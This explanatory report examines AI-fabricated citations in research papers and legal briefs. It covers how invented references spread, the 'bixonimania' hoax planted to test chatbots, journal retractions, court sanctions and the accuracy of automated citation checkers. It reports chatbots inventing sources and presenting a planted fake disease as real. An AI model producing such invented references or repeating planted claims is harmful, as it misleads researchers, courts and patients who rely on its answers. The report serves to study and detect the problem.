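OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, which supply data to many academic AI tools, appear not to create such records, so a tool that follows citations in these indexes will not come across an invented article. But if their software matches references too loosely, it may attach an invented reference to a real article with a similar title. That article then gains a false citation, and a reader who follows the link finds a real work and may not notice that it is the wrong one.

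In a separate test of 100 references, Tay found that, unlike chatbots, academic search tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit almost never give false references. They retrieve real papers, and ordinary code, not the language model, checks each citation. An article that exists only as a reference is therefore unlikely to spread through these tools. A retracted article or a hoax preprint could still spread through them, because both are real documents.

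### What the counts show

Unmatched references that other papers in Google Scholar also cite have become much more common since 2024 in all four archives that Zhao and colleagues studied. One explanation is that later papers copy them from earlier ones. But as models invent more references, more of them will also match each other by chance, and some of the "other papers" may be the journal version of the same preprint. The audit also left out titles that several papers cited consistently, so its figures could either overstate or understate copying.

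Han, Manoharan and colleagues, in *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, examined more than 3,200 papers on AI in education and related fields. They found 69 with at least one reference they could not verify, though some of these references may be simple mistakes or unusual publications. They were most surprised that non-existent articles can turn up in Google Scholar, where a careful author might check a reference.

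The conference papers that Xu and colleagues audited suggest that invented references were rarely repeated, at least up to 2025. Of the 739 invalid references they confirmed, only 46 had a title that appeared in three or more papers. There were nine different titles among these 46 references, and 16 of the references used the same wrong title for the AugMix paper. Copies in journals or at other conferences would not appear in this sample, and references invented in 2025 had little time to spread.

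The wrong AugMix title has 220 citations in Google Scholar, so a faulty reference can spread widely. But the error probably came from the conference website's "cite" button rather than from authors copying one another. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 72.6% of respondents said they mostly got their references from Google Scholar's "cite" button, and only 4.8% said they copied entries from other papers. Errors in shared sources may therefore spread further than errors in a single paper.

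A citation-only record is also weak evidence that a work is invented. One paper in the audit cited a 2018 article on using thermal maps to detect tampered computer hardware. Xu and colleagues found the article only in Google Scholar's citation records, where the same group of researchers kept citing it. Xu's team counted it as a ghost citation but suspects it may be an internal or restricted paper.

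### Copied, or invented twice?

When someone asks about a narrow subject, a model has few likely names, journals and title words to draw on. If 1,000 authors ask for sources on data in school governance, and the model gives the same invented title in one answer out of 50, twenty papers could cite it without any of them copying it from another paper.

How often this happens is uncertain. In the tests described earlier, only 4% of GPT-5's invented citations repeated a title it had already given, and the models Topaz and colleagues tested rarely reproduced a fabrication already in print. Most invented citations therefore seem unlikely to recur by chance. "Education governance and datafication" may be an exception, because the title is almost entirely keywords from the topic.

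The study of that phantom drew on 137 papers and found duplication in nearly 30% of cases. It also examined ten AI-written essays on datafication and school governance, in which 9.2% of the references were invented. One reference exactly matched the most common version of the phantom. A model may have invented the same article again, or, if the tool could search the web, it may have copied the reference from an existing paper.

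If documents cite the same non-existent source with different details, that is some evidence that AI tools invented it separately, since people who copy a reference usually copy the volume and page numbers too. Dataconomy reports that Andrew Heiss, who teaches at Georgia State University, found dozens of published articles citing variations of non-existent studies. However, such variations could also appear if an author copied a title and had an AI tool fill in or reformat the rest.

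Several kinds of data would help to separate the two explanations:

| Evidence | If authors copied the reference | If models invented it separately |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, pages and identifier | Usually identical, even where the numbers are arbitrary | Often different under the same title |
| Other references in the two papers | Unusual references or errors also recur | Little overlap beyond well-known works |
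| Dates | The later author could have seen the earlier paper or a record of it | Authors writing at the same time can share it |
| Repeated requests to the same model, without search | The exact reference hardly ever comes back | It comes back fairly often |

The last test seems the most practical. Researchers could take invented references that appear in several papers, ask models for sources on the same points thousands of times, and count exact matches. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* offers a good starting point, a public dataset from its audit of references generated by different models. Ideally, the test would use the models that were current when the papers were written, but developers eventually withdraw old models. For a single paper, the author's chat history could show where the reference came from.

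### Why "Varghese" did not spread

The best-known invented court case, "Varghese", has hardly spread, although the legal databases at first made it easy to find. The copy that Judge Castel attached to his sanctions opinion in *Mata* had a watermark with a warning not to cite it. UNC Law Library reports that Westlaw and Lexis both loaded the full text and added live links to the citations inside it, which led to other fake cases. Within a few days, both companies had replaced the text with an image without links and added disclaimers.

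By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* 289 times by Lexis's count and 265 times by Westlaw's. Only one of them, a federal appeals court, had cited "Varghese", and it did so as a warning while disciplining a lawyer in *Fletcher v. Experian*.

Lexis and Westlaw now put a notice above decisions that discuss suspected AI fabrications. On 5 June 2026 the notice appeared on 889 decisions in Lexis and 797 in Westlaw. The databases also try not to link the false citations, but both have occasionally linked a fake case to the real case that has the same citation. A loose matching program can make the same mistake with a scholarly reference.

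"Varghese" is a poor guide to what happens to other invented cases because it is probably the most famous fake case in the world, and a lawyer who looks it up will see warnings immediately. Databases can label a false case only after someone has exposed it, and an invented authority in an order that nobody appealed may carry no warning. In the CorMedix matter, lawyers in another lawsuit submitted the faulty opinion to their own judge before its errors became widely known.

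The citation counts also cover only court decisions. If lawyers copy a fake case from one another, it will appear first in their briefs, and many briefs never lead to a decision that mentions it. Judges who penalise lawyers often name the false cases, so a researcher could check whether any of those names recur in unrelated disputes.

### A disease invented as a test

When someone publishes a false source under a unique name, any later use of that name almost certainly goes back to the planted text rather than to a separate invention. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, did this in 2024 with a disease she called bixonimania. Feltman describes it in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* as an explanation for sore, itchy eyes after too much screen time.

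Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether AI Knew It Was Fake* reports that a researcher's team put two posts on Medium and two papers on a preprint server. She wanted to trace how language models take in and pass on information. The papers contained obvious jokes, including thanks to colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and stated that the research was made up.

According to Gadget Review's *AI Chatbots Confidently Diagnosed a Disease That Doesn’t Exist*, Microsoft's Copilot described bixonimania as a "rare condition" on 13 April 2024. Google's Gemini linked it to blue light, and Perplexity gave figures for how common it was. ChatGPT suggested it to users who asked about eyelid problems without naming the disease.

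The preprints seem to have gone online after Copilot's answer, so Copilot may have relied on the blog posts alone. It probably found them by searching the web, because a few weeks is very little time to collect new text, train a model on it and release the model.

People repeated the false source too. *'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers at a medical institute in India cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal. The journal retracted their paper when the hoax came out. Osmanovic Thunström believes the paper made chatbots more likely to treat the disease as real, because a peer-reviewed journal now mentioned it. This is plausible, but showing it would require asking the chatbots the same questions before and after the *Cureus* paper appeared.

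The experiment is good evidence that false material can pass from a web page to a chatbot, and from a preprint to a journal article. It is weaker evidence about fabricated citations, because the planted preprints existed. Anyone who checked the reference in *Cureus* would have found a real document and had to read it to discover that it was a joke.

It is also hard to know how much of the chatbots' behaviour came from the planted texts. A chatbot may accept a made-up term because the user asks about it as if it were real. Asking chatbots about a second invented disease that nobody had written about would show how often this happens. ChatGPT's answers to people who mentioned only eyelid problems are stronger evidence that the texts had an influence, since those users had not supplied the disease's name.

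One invented disease is not enough to estimate how often false sources are repeated. An experimenter would need to plant many false sources, vary the type of website and the number of pages that mention each one, and then ask several tools the same questions. Doing this on the open web could put more false claims into medical journals, so it would be safer to give the tools a private search engine that mixes the planted pages with real ones.

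### Do models learn false references in training?

AI tools might also repeat an invented source by a slower route, through their training data. Developers train models on published papers, so a model could learn a false reference and later write it from memory. Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn today's hallucinations this way, and Xu and colleagues say it may happen. Neither study tested the idea, and Tay thinks any single false reference is too rare in the training data to have much effect.

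An experiment with real papers gives a rough idea of how often a source must be repeated before a model can reproduce its reference accurately. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) had GPT-4.1 suggest five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and compared the 100 references with the real records. Nineteen were entirely invented. Among the other 81, references to highly cited papers were more accurate, and the model reproduced those with more than about 1,000 citations almost word for word.

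Niimi also fitted an S-shaped curve relating accuracy to the natural logarithm of the number of citations, *c*. The midpoint of the curve, where the model moves from guessing towards recall, is at

ln *c* = 2.360 / 0.523 ≈ 4.5

This corresponds to about 90 citations, and Niimi gives the figure as roughly 100.

The wrong AugMix title, with 220 citations, is above that threshold, but the phantom education article, with 43, is below it, and a typical invented reference, which appears in only one or two papers, is far below it. A model may learn an invented article less easily than this comparison suggests, because a real paper with 100 citations usually also has an abstract, a web page and other text that mentions it. The study was small and covered only one model and one field, so the threshold could be quite different for other models or fields.

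The experiment by Topaz and colleagues comes closest to a direct test. The models rarely reproduced the 50 published fabrications, even when given the passages that originally cited them. However, many of the fabrications may have been too recent to be in the training data, and most had probably appeared in only one paper.

Tay suggests checking whether models produce older false references more often than one would expect. Elsevier's invented example article is a good candidate because it had more than 500 citations by 2019. Researchers could turn off web search, ask models for sources on how to write a scientific article, and see how often the invented one appears. They could also ask for the full title of the AugMix paper and count how many answers give the wrong one. If models seldom repeat even these errors, they are unlikely to be learning the much rarer references that AI tools invent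 today.

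## What happens after an invented source is found?

Usually, nothing happens that a reader would notice. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the 2,810 biomedical papers in which Topaz and colleagues found fabricated references in February 2026, or all but about 45. According to Retraction Watch, the team checked the Retraction Watch Database, a public record of retractions and related notices, and other places for signs of action.

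Many of the affected papers were too new for anyone to have dealt with them. If the archive added papers at a steady pace, the audit's yearly rates imply that about three quarters of the affected papers date from January 2025 or later. But lack of time doesn't fully explain the lack of action. On the same assumption, about 280 affected papers date from 2023. Even if all 45 papers with a notice came from that year, publishers had acted on only one in six of those 280 after at least two years.

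Some of the 280 were probably false alarms. In many other cases, the publisher may not have known, because someone has to look for the cited work and report that it does not exist. Retraction Watch's *Wiley investigating book chapter on biodiversity for fake references* (2026) describes an ecologist who tried in September 2026 to look up a study cited in a 2024 book and found no record of it. She asked to remain anonymous because she feared retaliation from the chapter's authors.

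Nobody has a reliable count of retractions over false references. Columbia Nursing reports that Topaz's team asked research-integrity databases to create a separate category for them. Without one, a researcher would have to count these retractions by reading the notices, some of which give several reasons.

### What have journals done in known cases?

Journals have treated the publicly known cases very differently. 李 and 梅 (2026), in *谁的锅？* (roughly, "Whose fault is it?"), describe the first three in the table below. The other three involve faulty papers with journal editors as authors. Retraction Watch covers the first of these in *Editors of higher education journal coauthor editorial with fake references* and *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026), the second in *Springer Nature flags paper with fabricated reference* (2025), and the third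 in *Publisher to issue corrections to papers with fake references*.

| Paper | What was wrong | What the journal or publisher did | Time since publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of falling fertility in Hong Kong | Some invented references | Retracted it, December 2025 | Two months |
| Article on biased medical algorithms, *Journal of Medical Ethics* | Invented references, signs of manipulated peer review | Retracted it, May 2026 | Eight months |
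| Commentary on the ageing brain, *PNAS* | Most of its dozen or so references untraceable, AI-generated figure | Retracted it, July 2026 | Nine months |
| Editorial, *Journal of Further and Higher Education* | At least nine of 31 references faulty | Retracted it, November 2026 | Six months |
| Article criticising the website PubPeer, *DARU Journal of Pharmaceutical Sciences* | Five of 17 references to nonexistent works | Added an editor's note, November 2025 | Six days |
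| Two articles on footballers, *Biology of Sport* | Two nonexistent works in one article, 16 in the other | Promised corrections | Not reported |

The number of false references does not explain these outcomes. One *Biology of Sport* article cites 16 works that do not exist and four real papers with invented details, yet the journal plans only to correct it. The editor denies using AI and says he will fix the references.

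The *DARU* note promised action after an investigation. Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026) reports that the journal had still not taken that action. Springer Nature publishes the journal for a university in Tehran, and its publishing director called the case complex because an outside party owns the journal. The editor-in-chief, who is also the article's last author, said that two co-authors had used ChatGPT to check the references for mistakes and that this had "caused issues".

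Delays like this are common. PubPeer lets readers comment on published papers, and Retraction Watch reports that 20,784 papers had comments there before they were retracted. The median gap between the first comment and the retraction was 10 months. For expressions of concern, which are a journal's public warnings that it has doubts about a paper, the median was 11 months. Both medians exclude papers on which journals never acted. Even if a reader had complained about a late-2025 paper on the day it was published, a retraction by the February audit would have been unlikely.

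### Should a journal correct the paper or retract it?

Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of two leading medical journals, want journals to retract any paper with a hallucinated reference. In a commentary published with the *Lancet* audit, they argue that authors are responsible for everything in a paper and that retractions might make other authors check more carefully.

Cabanac, who found himself credited with a nonexistent article, also thinks that such papers do not belong in the literature, and compares one to "a plane flying with inexistent bolts". But Naddaf and Quill report that he would have the publisher promptly issue an expression of concern and then decide whether to correct or retract the paper. Springer Nature corrects a paper if the authors can document how the error got in and show that the rest is reliable, but Graf, its research-integrity director, says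 that false references more often reflect broader problems with the content. Topaz would retract a paper if the false references are central to its conclusions and correct it if there are only one or two incidental ones.

These positions depend partly on whether a false reference signals other faults, and some indirect evidence suggests that it can. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) cites an analysis of 775,000 articles that had cited retracted papers. Journals had retracted 1.43% of these articles too, 12 times the general rate. The share rose from 0.98% for articles with one retracted reference to 9.58% for those with five. Citing a retracted paper is a different fault from citing an invented one, but the pattern supports treating a long list of bad references more severely than a single one.

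Whether the author committed misconduct is a separate dispute. David Resnik, a bioethicist, and Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity, argue that inventing references can be misconduct when the references serve as data. A review article draws its conclusions from the works it cites, so inventing some of them is like inventing patients in a clinical trial. For other papers, Hosseini still wants a public correction, even if the findings do not change. Renee Hoch, who heads publication ethics at PLOS, points out that misconduct involves intent and that institutions, not journals, decide whether it occurred. An author who trusted a chatbot may not have meant to deceive, but a review built on invented studies is unreliable either way, so a journal can retract it without first settling whether the author committed misconduct.

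The corrected paper in the *International Dental Journal*, about using ChatGPT to estimate the carbon emissions of dental practices, is an easy case for most of these tests. One reference credited Cabanac with an article in *Nature* whose title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021. Two months after he reported the error, the journal changed the reference to the preprint. A co-author said the error did not affect the conclusions. Bauchner and Rivara's rule would still require retraction. Topaz and Hosseini would presumably accept the correction, and Springer Nature's test would allow it if the authors could show that the rest of the paper was sound. Under Cabanac's approach, the paper would have carried a warning until it was corrected.

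Correction seems proportionate here, but it only ensures that the reference leads to a real work. A reader would still have to open the preprint to see whether it supports the sentence in the dental paper.

The *PNAS* commentary is a harder case. Its authors said they had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed identifiers into formatted references and had not checked the output. If so, they had presumably chosen real papers, and correcting the reference list might have been enough. The journal retracted the commentary anyway, though it also objected to the AI-generated figure.

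Retracting every affected paper would be an enormous task. *Nature*'s rough estimate of 110,000 affected publications from 2025 is more than eight times the 13,210 papers that journals first retracted in 2023, a record at the time. Publishers would also have to confirm each case by hand. İlter had to withdraw earlier findings of fabrication because the software had joined identifiers to the text that followed them and mistaken fragments of tables for references. It would be more realistic for publishers to check each paper quickly by hand and issue an expression of concern, which would warn readers during the months an investigation usually takes.

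### Replacing the reference but keeping the claim

In 2026 a psychologist at an English hospital could not find two references from an article in *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* about mental health after bowel surgery. She asked the hospital's librarian, Jessica Waite, who found that 12 of the article's 14 references did not exist. Retraction Watch then asked the author about them.

The author said she had supported each claim with published literature over five years of work and had submitted the wrong draft by accident. She said AI tools had added false references as she refined the text, and she had kept some to verify later. She sent a new list of 21 sources, of which Retraction Watch could verify only four. The PDFs she sent of what she called the original sources included real articles, but most did not match the list. A third list had 25 sources, all of which seemed real. She wrote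 that "the article content and all claims remain unchanged."

If an author read a paper and a tool later garbled its details, a correction can restore the original source, and a saved copy or an earlier draft may confirm it. Otherwise the author has to search for a source that fits the existing sentence, as Rudge suspected Deloitte had done. Two replacement lists for the bowel-surgery article, the first mostly unverifiable, suggest that at least some of its claims were sourced this way, but they do not prove it, because an author can also lose track of papers she did read.

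In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, Topaz gives a similar explanation for many false references. An author states something as fact, drawing on memory, general knowledge or the AI tool itself, and then asks AI for a citation.

Some cases are innocent, too. An AI app inserted a false reference into one of Topaz's own papers while he was using it to polish the text, and the reference got past several rounds of review before an editor noticed. A claim can also be true and well known even if the author first cited nothing for it, and a source found later may serve readers well. But someone who searches only for support will often find some and miss the studies that contradict the claim. When a correction changes 12 of 14 references and no claims, the journal should at least ask whether the new sources would have led to the same article.

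### Why do corrections miss people who used the first version?

Correcting the journal's copy of a paper does not change the PDF on a colleague's computer, a guideline that has already cited the paper or a report that repeated its claim without naming it. Readers of those documents would have to check the journal's page to learn of the problem. Similarly, the lawyers who had submitted the CorMedix opinion in the Outlook case had to withdraw their own filing.

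People also keep citing real papers after they are retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) examined a random sample of 400 papers retracted at least two years earlier. Of the 397 listed in the citation index OpenAlex, 212 (53%) were cited by at least one work published a year or more after the retraction. Allowing for sampling error, the range is 48% to 58%.

The one-year gap rules out many citing papers that were already in press when the retraction was issued. But a single citation was enough to count, and some citations may have mentioned the retraction or criticised the paper. The researchers tried to determine how the citing works used the retracted ones, but this part of the study failed its own accuracy check, confirming 24 of 32 test citations when it needed 28. The 53% figure therefore shows that citation continues, but it doesn't measure how often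 anyone was misled.

Invented sources are probably harder to correct in this way. When a journal retracts a real article, it can attach the notice to the article's page, where later authors may see it. An invented article has no page, so the journal can correct only the paper that cited it, and an author who copied the reference may never look at that paper again. Columbia Nursing quotes Topaz as saying that some of the 18 false references in the surgical paper described earlier already appear in other papers and in systematic reviews. A notice on the surgical paper will not reach those reviews unless someone contacts their authors.

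AI tools can also keep using papers after they have been retracted. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* estimates that peS2o, a collection of scholarly papers for training language models, contains about 12,229 retracted papers, roughly a third of those it searched for. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, researchers asked three chatbots one question about each of 93 retracted articles on stem cells. ChatGPT based 74 of its answers on retracted articles, Grok 3 based 53 and DeepSeek one. The questions came from the retracted articles, so these figures do not show how often the problem arises in normal use. DeepSeek's low number may also reflect a failure to identify the articles rather than caution.

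A few people try to tell those affected about corrections. Cabanac has posted comments on more than 1,700 articles that cite retracted, withdrawn or removed papers. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed the scholar Sarah Richardson about a hallucinated citation involving her work. She was surprised to hear from an editor about it. This work is useful but depends on volunteers or unusually conscientious editors.

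### Do penalties deter lawyers?

Courts have more ways to respond than journals do. A journal can warn readers about a paper but usually leaves any punishment to the author's employer. After the Hong Kong retraction, for instance, the corresponding author gave up his post as an associate dean. A judge can punish the lawyer, order compensation for the other side and cancel a faulty ruling. Most of the examples below come from UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* (2026).

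| Remedy | Example | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | $15,000 for each lawyer in *Whiting v. City of Athens* | Punishes the lawyers |
| Fee award | More than $55,000 in *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort* | Pays the opponent for the work that the false citations caused |
| Suspension | Three months in *Rivera v. Triad Properties* | Keeps the lawyer out of that court |
| Publicity | The *Heimkes* lawyer must file the court's ruling in each of his cases for a year | Warns other judges and clients |
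| Dismissal | The plaintiffs' claims in *Couvrette* | Ends the claims for good |
| Vacated order | *Payne v. State* | Gives the losing party a new ruling |

Some of these remedies affect people other than the lawyer who used AI. The plaintiffs in *Couvrette* lost their claims, and their local counsel had to pay 15% of the other side's fees for the summary-judgment briefing, over $14,000, for not "meaningfully" taking part in the case. The Delaware judge mentioned earlier spared local counsel in a similar position.

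Penalties have grown a great deal since the $5,000 fine in *Mata*, and so has the number of cases. UIC Law Library counts 367 federal cases in 2025 and more than 220 in the first three months of 2026. It is tempting to conclude that sanctions do not work. But the number of recorded cases depends on several things at once:

recorded cases = filings × share drafted with AI × share of those with false citations × share that courts catch and write about

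Sanctions are meant to make AI-drafted filings less likely to contain false citations. Suppose they halve that likelihood while the number of AI-drafted filings triples and courts catch twice as large a share of the errors. The number of recorded cases would still triple. The rise in cases may also be leading judges to impose larger penalties.

The rulings in *Couvrette*, *Rivera* and *Heimkes* date from 30 and 31 March 2026, too late to deter anyone whose filing is in the first-quarter count. The lower worldwide counts later in 2026 don't prove that sanctions work either, because they are incomplete and Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI tools.

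Penalties will probably have only a modest effect. If a lawyer has a one in 100 chance of getting caught, a $50,000 penalty has an expected cost of $500, which may be less than the cost of checking a long brief. Many lawyers make no such calculation, because they believe the cases are real or that a colleague has checked them. Larger penalties may work better on firms, which can require someone to open every case before filing. Most US entries in Charlotin's database involve people without a lawyer, who have no law licence to lose.

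Repeat offenses are more direct evidence that a sanction failed to deter a lawyer, but only if they came after the sanction. UIC Law Library mentions two lawyers whose AI errors turned up in three federal district courts, and Pfefferkorn found five lawyers who appeared in her data more than once. But courts often rule months after a filing, so a lawyer may have submitted the second false citation before receiving any penalty for the first.

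To test properly whether penalties deter false citations, researchers would have to check every citation in random samples of briefs from several courts, before and after one of them imposed a large, well-publicised penalty. If the share of briefs with false citations fell faster in that court than in similar courts, the penalty probably helped. Until someone does this, fee awards are easier to justify than penalties meant to deter, because they compensate opponents for looking up the invented cases even if they don't change what other lawyers do.

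## Which checks catch invented sources, and what do they miss?

Checking every citation in a large sample of briefs or papers is practical only with software. Programs can quickly test whether a cited work exists, but they also flag many real works as nonexistent. Testing whether a work supports the claim it is cited for is harder.

### Six checks, in order

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) sorted citation errors in US court filings by type. Some types show up in a database lookup, while others require someone to open the case. The same is true of errors in scholarly references. A full check of a case citation or a scholarly reference has about six steps, each of which can expose errors that the earlier steps miss.

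A citation can pass every other check and still rely on a case that has been overruled. In 1984 the US Supreme Court held in *Chevron* that courts should defer to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, but it overruled that decision in 2024. A brief could still cite *Chevron* correctly, quote it word for word and describe it accurately. Vaquill AI's *Is CourtListener Reliable?* uses this example to point out that CourtListener, a free database of US court opinions, does not mark overruled cases.

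| Check | A citation that could pass the earlier checks but fails this one | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| The identifier leads to a work | The invented 2022 article on mental health, whose DOI leads to nothing | Naddaf and Quill |
| The title exists | A paper on CodeMixBench, cited with its correct identifier but an altered title | İlter |
| The authors match | A computing-education reference with a real title and invented authors | *Testing Our Foundations* |
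| The quotation appears | *Chambers v. NASCO*, a real Supreme Court case, quoted in words it does not contain | Liu and colleagues |
| The source supports the claim | *Blackwell v. Eskin*, a real case, cited for a rule about proving defamation that it does not discuss | Liu and colleagues |
| The source is still valid | *Chevron*, cited as current law | Vaquill AI |

For court cases, the volume and page number serve as the identifier, and the case name serves as the title.

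Checking identifiers alone misses most false references. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built a test set of real and false references to compare citation checkers. A program that tested only whether each DOI worked caught 21.8% of the false references. This check misses false references that have no DOI or use a working DOI that belongs to another paper.

### How an automated checker works

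Xu and colleagues built a program called CiteVerifier for their audit of conference papers. It works in four steps:

1. Software splits the printed reference into authors, title, year and so on.
2. CiteVerifier searches for the title among references it has already verified, then in the computer-science index DBLP and Google Scholar, and finally on the web.
3. If it finds no match, a language model splits the reference again, in case the first attempt garbled the title, and CiteVerifier repeats the search.
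4. CiteVerifier scores how similar the cited title is to the closest title it found. It accepts the reference if the score is above 0.9.

The score depends on how many single-character changes would turn one title into the other. On the usual scale, an 80-character title can differ by up to seven characters and still pass. This allows for typing errors, but it can also let through a false title that differs from a real one by a short word.

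Xu and colleagues chose 0.9 as the cutoff because only 0.4% of references from real papers scored that low, compared with 50.3% of AI-generated ones. About half of the AI-generated references were real, so the 50.3% doesn't measure the share of fabrications that CiteVerifier catches. Hand checks are better evidence. The team checked 400 rejected AI-generated references and found that only eight had been rejected by mistake. All 400 of the accepted ones they checked were real.

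Published papers are a harder test because nearly all their references are genuine. Even 0.4% of the 2.2 million conference references would be about 8,800. After the team removed extraction errors, the 2,530 flagged references mentioned earlier remained, and only 739 of them were invalid.

The team also checked 400 accepted references from the conference papers and found no invalid ones. This suggests that a typical accepted reference is valid, but the collection is so large that many invalid ones could still have been missed. A sample of 400 with no errors is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, or some 16,000 invalid references, over 20 times the number found.

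CiteVerifier also accepts references that pair a real title with invented authors. Russinovich and colleagues designed RefChecker to catch them. It looks up each reference in several databases, searches the web for those it cannot confirm, and ignores differences in year or venue. One scan of a whole conference cost about $0.04 per paper. At that rate, scanning 5,000 papers would cost roughly $200, not including the time people spend checking the results.

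That extra time can be considerable. Badalova and Mayr ran five checkers on 104 references from three documents, after verifying each reference by hand.

| Checker | Problem references caught, out of 33 | Real references wrongly flagged, out of 71 |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Three documents are too few to rank the tools reliably, and the problem references included real works cited with the wrong venue or publication status. But every tool wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the genuine references. Badalova and Mayr blame incomplete records, gaps in the databases and errors in extracting references from PDF files.

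### How one audit's estimate fell from 17% to 0.14%

In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models were untraceable. A reader then asked how that figure fitted the paper's breakdown of the errors. İlter rechecked the data and found that the checking software had produced most of the result.

The software had read the references from PDF files, in which spaces between words often disappear. If a DOI ran straight into the next piece of text, the software treated both as one long identifier, which naturally led nowhere. It labelled 939 of 5,514 extracted references "phantoms". İlter compared these with the files from which the authors had typeset their papers:

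- 652 were references to real works that a new automated check could confirm.
- 42 were real works with faulty details, web pages and similar sources, or references that the new check could not test.
- 37 needed a check by hand, which found no fabrications.
- 208 matched no reference in the papers and were probably pieces of tables, captions or broken lines.

None of the 939 turned out to be fabricated. The software also extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers. Those 16 papers contained a third of all the references and, as İlter later found, most of the fabrications.

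İlter's second version, from November 2026, took the references directly from the authors' files. It tested the identifiers, compared titles and searched two large indexes. If a database did not respond, the program recorded the reference as "not checked" instead of "not found". Of the 9,012 scholarly references it could check, this first pass flagged 49 as possible fabrications.

İlter then searched again for every doubtful reference, this time comparing authors too, and reviewed all 326 by hand. Thirteen were fabricated, or 0.14% of the 9,012. The first pass had flagged only five of them:

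precision (share of flagged references that were fabricated) = 5 / 49 ≈ 10%

recall (share of known fabrications that the first pass flagged) = 5 / 13 ≈ 38%

The first pass had classed the other eight as partial matches because their titles resembled those of real works. Comparing authors was of limited help, since only four of the 67 references with a title resembling a real one but different authors were fabricated.

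Wrong authors are not always a sign of AI. One reference credited a 2023 feature in *Nature* to "Jo, A.", apparently from the name of its illustrator, Paweł Jońca. İlter suspects faulty automatic records caused the error.

The true number of fabrications may be higher than 13. The first pass accepted a reference if its title or identifier led to a matching title, and İlter compared authors only for the doubtful ones. A reference with a real title and invented authors could therefore have passed, and *Testing Our Foundations* found that this kind of hallucinated reference was common. İlter also prepared the verdicts with an AI assistant, and no second person checked them independently. The corrected figure is therefore inexact, though far more credible than 17%.

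Two of the 50 papers contained 11 of the 13 fabrications. One of them credited a paper to an author called "The AI Guy". Of these two papers, one also had the most partial matches in the collection, and the other had the most real works cited with wrong identifiers. An editor with little time could reasonably start with papers that have several odd references.

### Why are most alarms false?

Even a fairly accurate checker raises mostly false alarms when fabrications are rare, because it has so many more real references to get wrong. Let *p* be the share of references that are fabricated, *d* the share of fabrications the checker flags, and *f* the share of real references it wrongly flags. Then:

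share of alarms that are correct = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Kim and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, working without search, flagged 47.6% of false references and 5.0% of real ones. If 2% of references were hallucinated, a share they consider realistic, 10,000 references would include 200 false ones. Gemini would flag about 95 of these and 490 of the 9,800 real ones, so only 16% of the references it flagged would be false. At İlter's rate of 0.14%, about one flagged reference in 75 would be false.

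The last column below applies the formula to other results from their main test, again assuming that 2% of references are false.

| Checker | False references flagged | Real references flagged | Alarms that would be correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI test only | 21.8% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.6% | 5.0% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.6% | 16.1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
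| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| Two-stage check with Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

Database searches helped GPT-5.1 find more false references, but it still flagged nearly half of the real ones. It tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although real papers are often missing from individual databases. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or its details conflict, and sending the uncertain cases to a person.

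The two-stage check uses a program with fixed rules to decide the clear cases and a language model to investigate the rest. It did best by far, but Kim and colleagues developed the program alongside the test set and treat its result as an upper limit. They also made most of the false references by altering real ones, so all the rates could differ for references in submitted papers.

Recent papers cause more false alarms. Without search, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of the real papers in the main test, where most were from 2021 to 2023. It wrongly flagged 75.9% of real papers from 2024 and 2025. Many of these later papers came out after its training data ended, and it treated unfamiliar work as suspicious. Searching may not fully solve this, because databases are also slow to add new papers.

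Language models have become better at telling valid references from invalid ones. Xu and colleagues asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 to judge 50 valid and 50 invalid references, and the models were right only 38% of the time on average, which is worse than guessing. The most accurate, ERNIE, caught all 50 invalid references but also rejected 44 of the valid ones. Sonnet 4.6 did much better in *HALLMARK*, although the two tests used different references.

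Checkers are still far from being able to reject papers automatically. Suppose 0.14% of references are fabricated and a checker catches 90% of them. For at least half of its alarms to be correct, it must wrongly flag no more than about one in 770 real references.

### Screening submissions to ICLR 2026

The screening of ICLR submissions shows that a checker can work at scale when people review the results. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, flagged 9,000 of more than 700,000 references, or about 1.3%. According to Naddaf and Quill, the errors included unknown titles, broken DOIs and authors with no connection to the cited work.

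ICLR (2026) acknowledges that the system had "a significant false positive rate". For example, it would flag a real paper if the authors had translated its title into English. The area chairs, who each oversee a group of submissions, reviewed the flagged references first. The programme chairs then rechecked them all, so at least three people looked at each affected paper. Authors could appeal a rejection.

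The organisers rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions without full review for violations of all kinds, so at least about 220 of the roughly 1,000 manuscripts with flagged references must not have been rejected for hallucinated references. Some of those were presumably false alarms, and authors may have withdrawn others.

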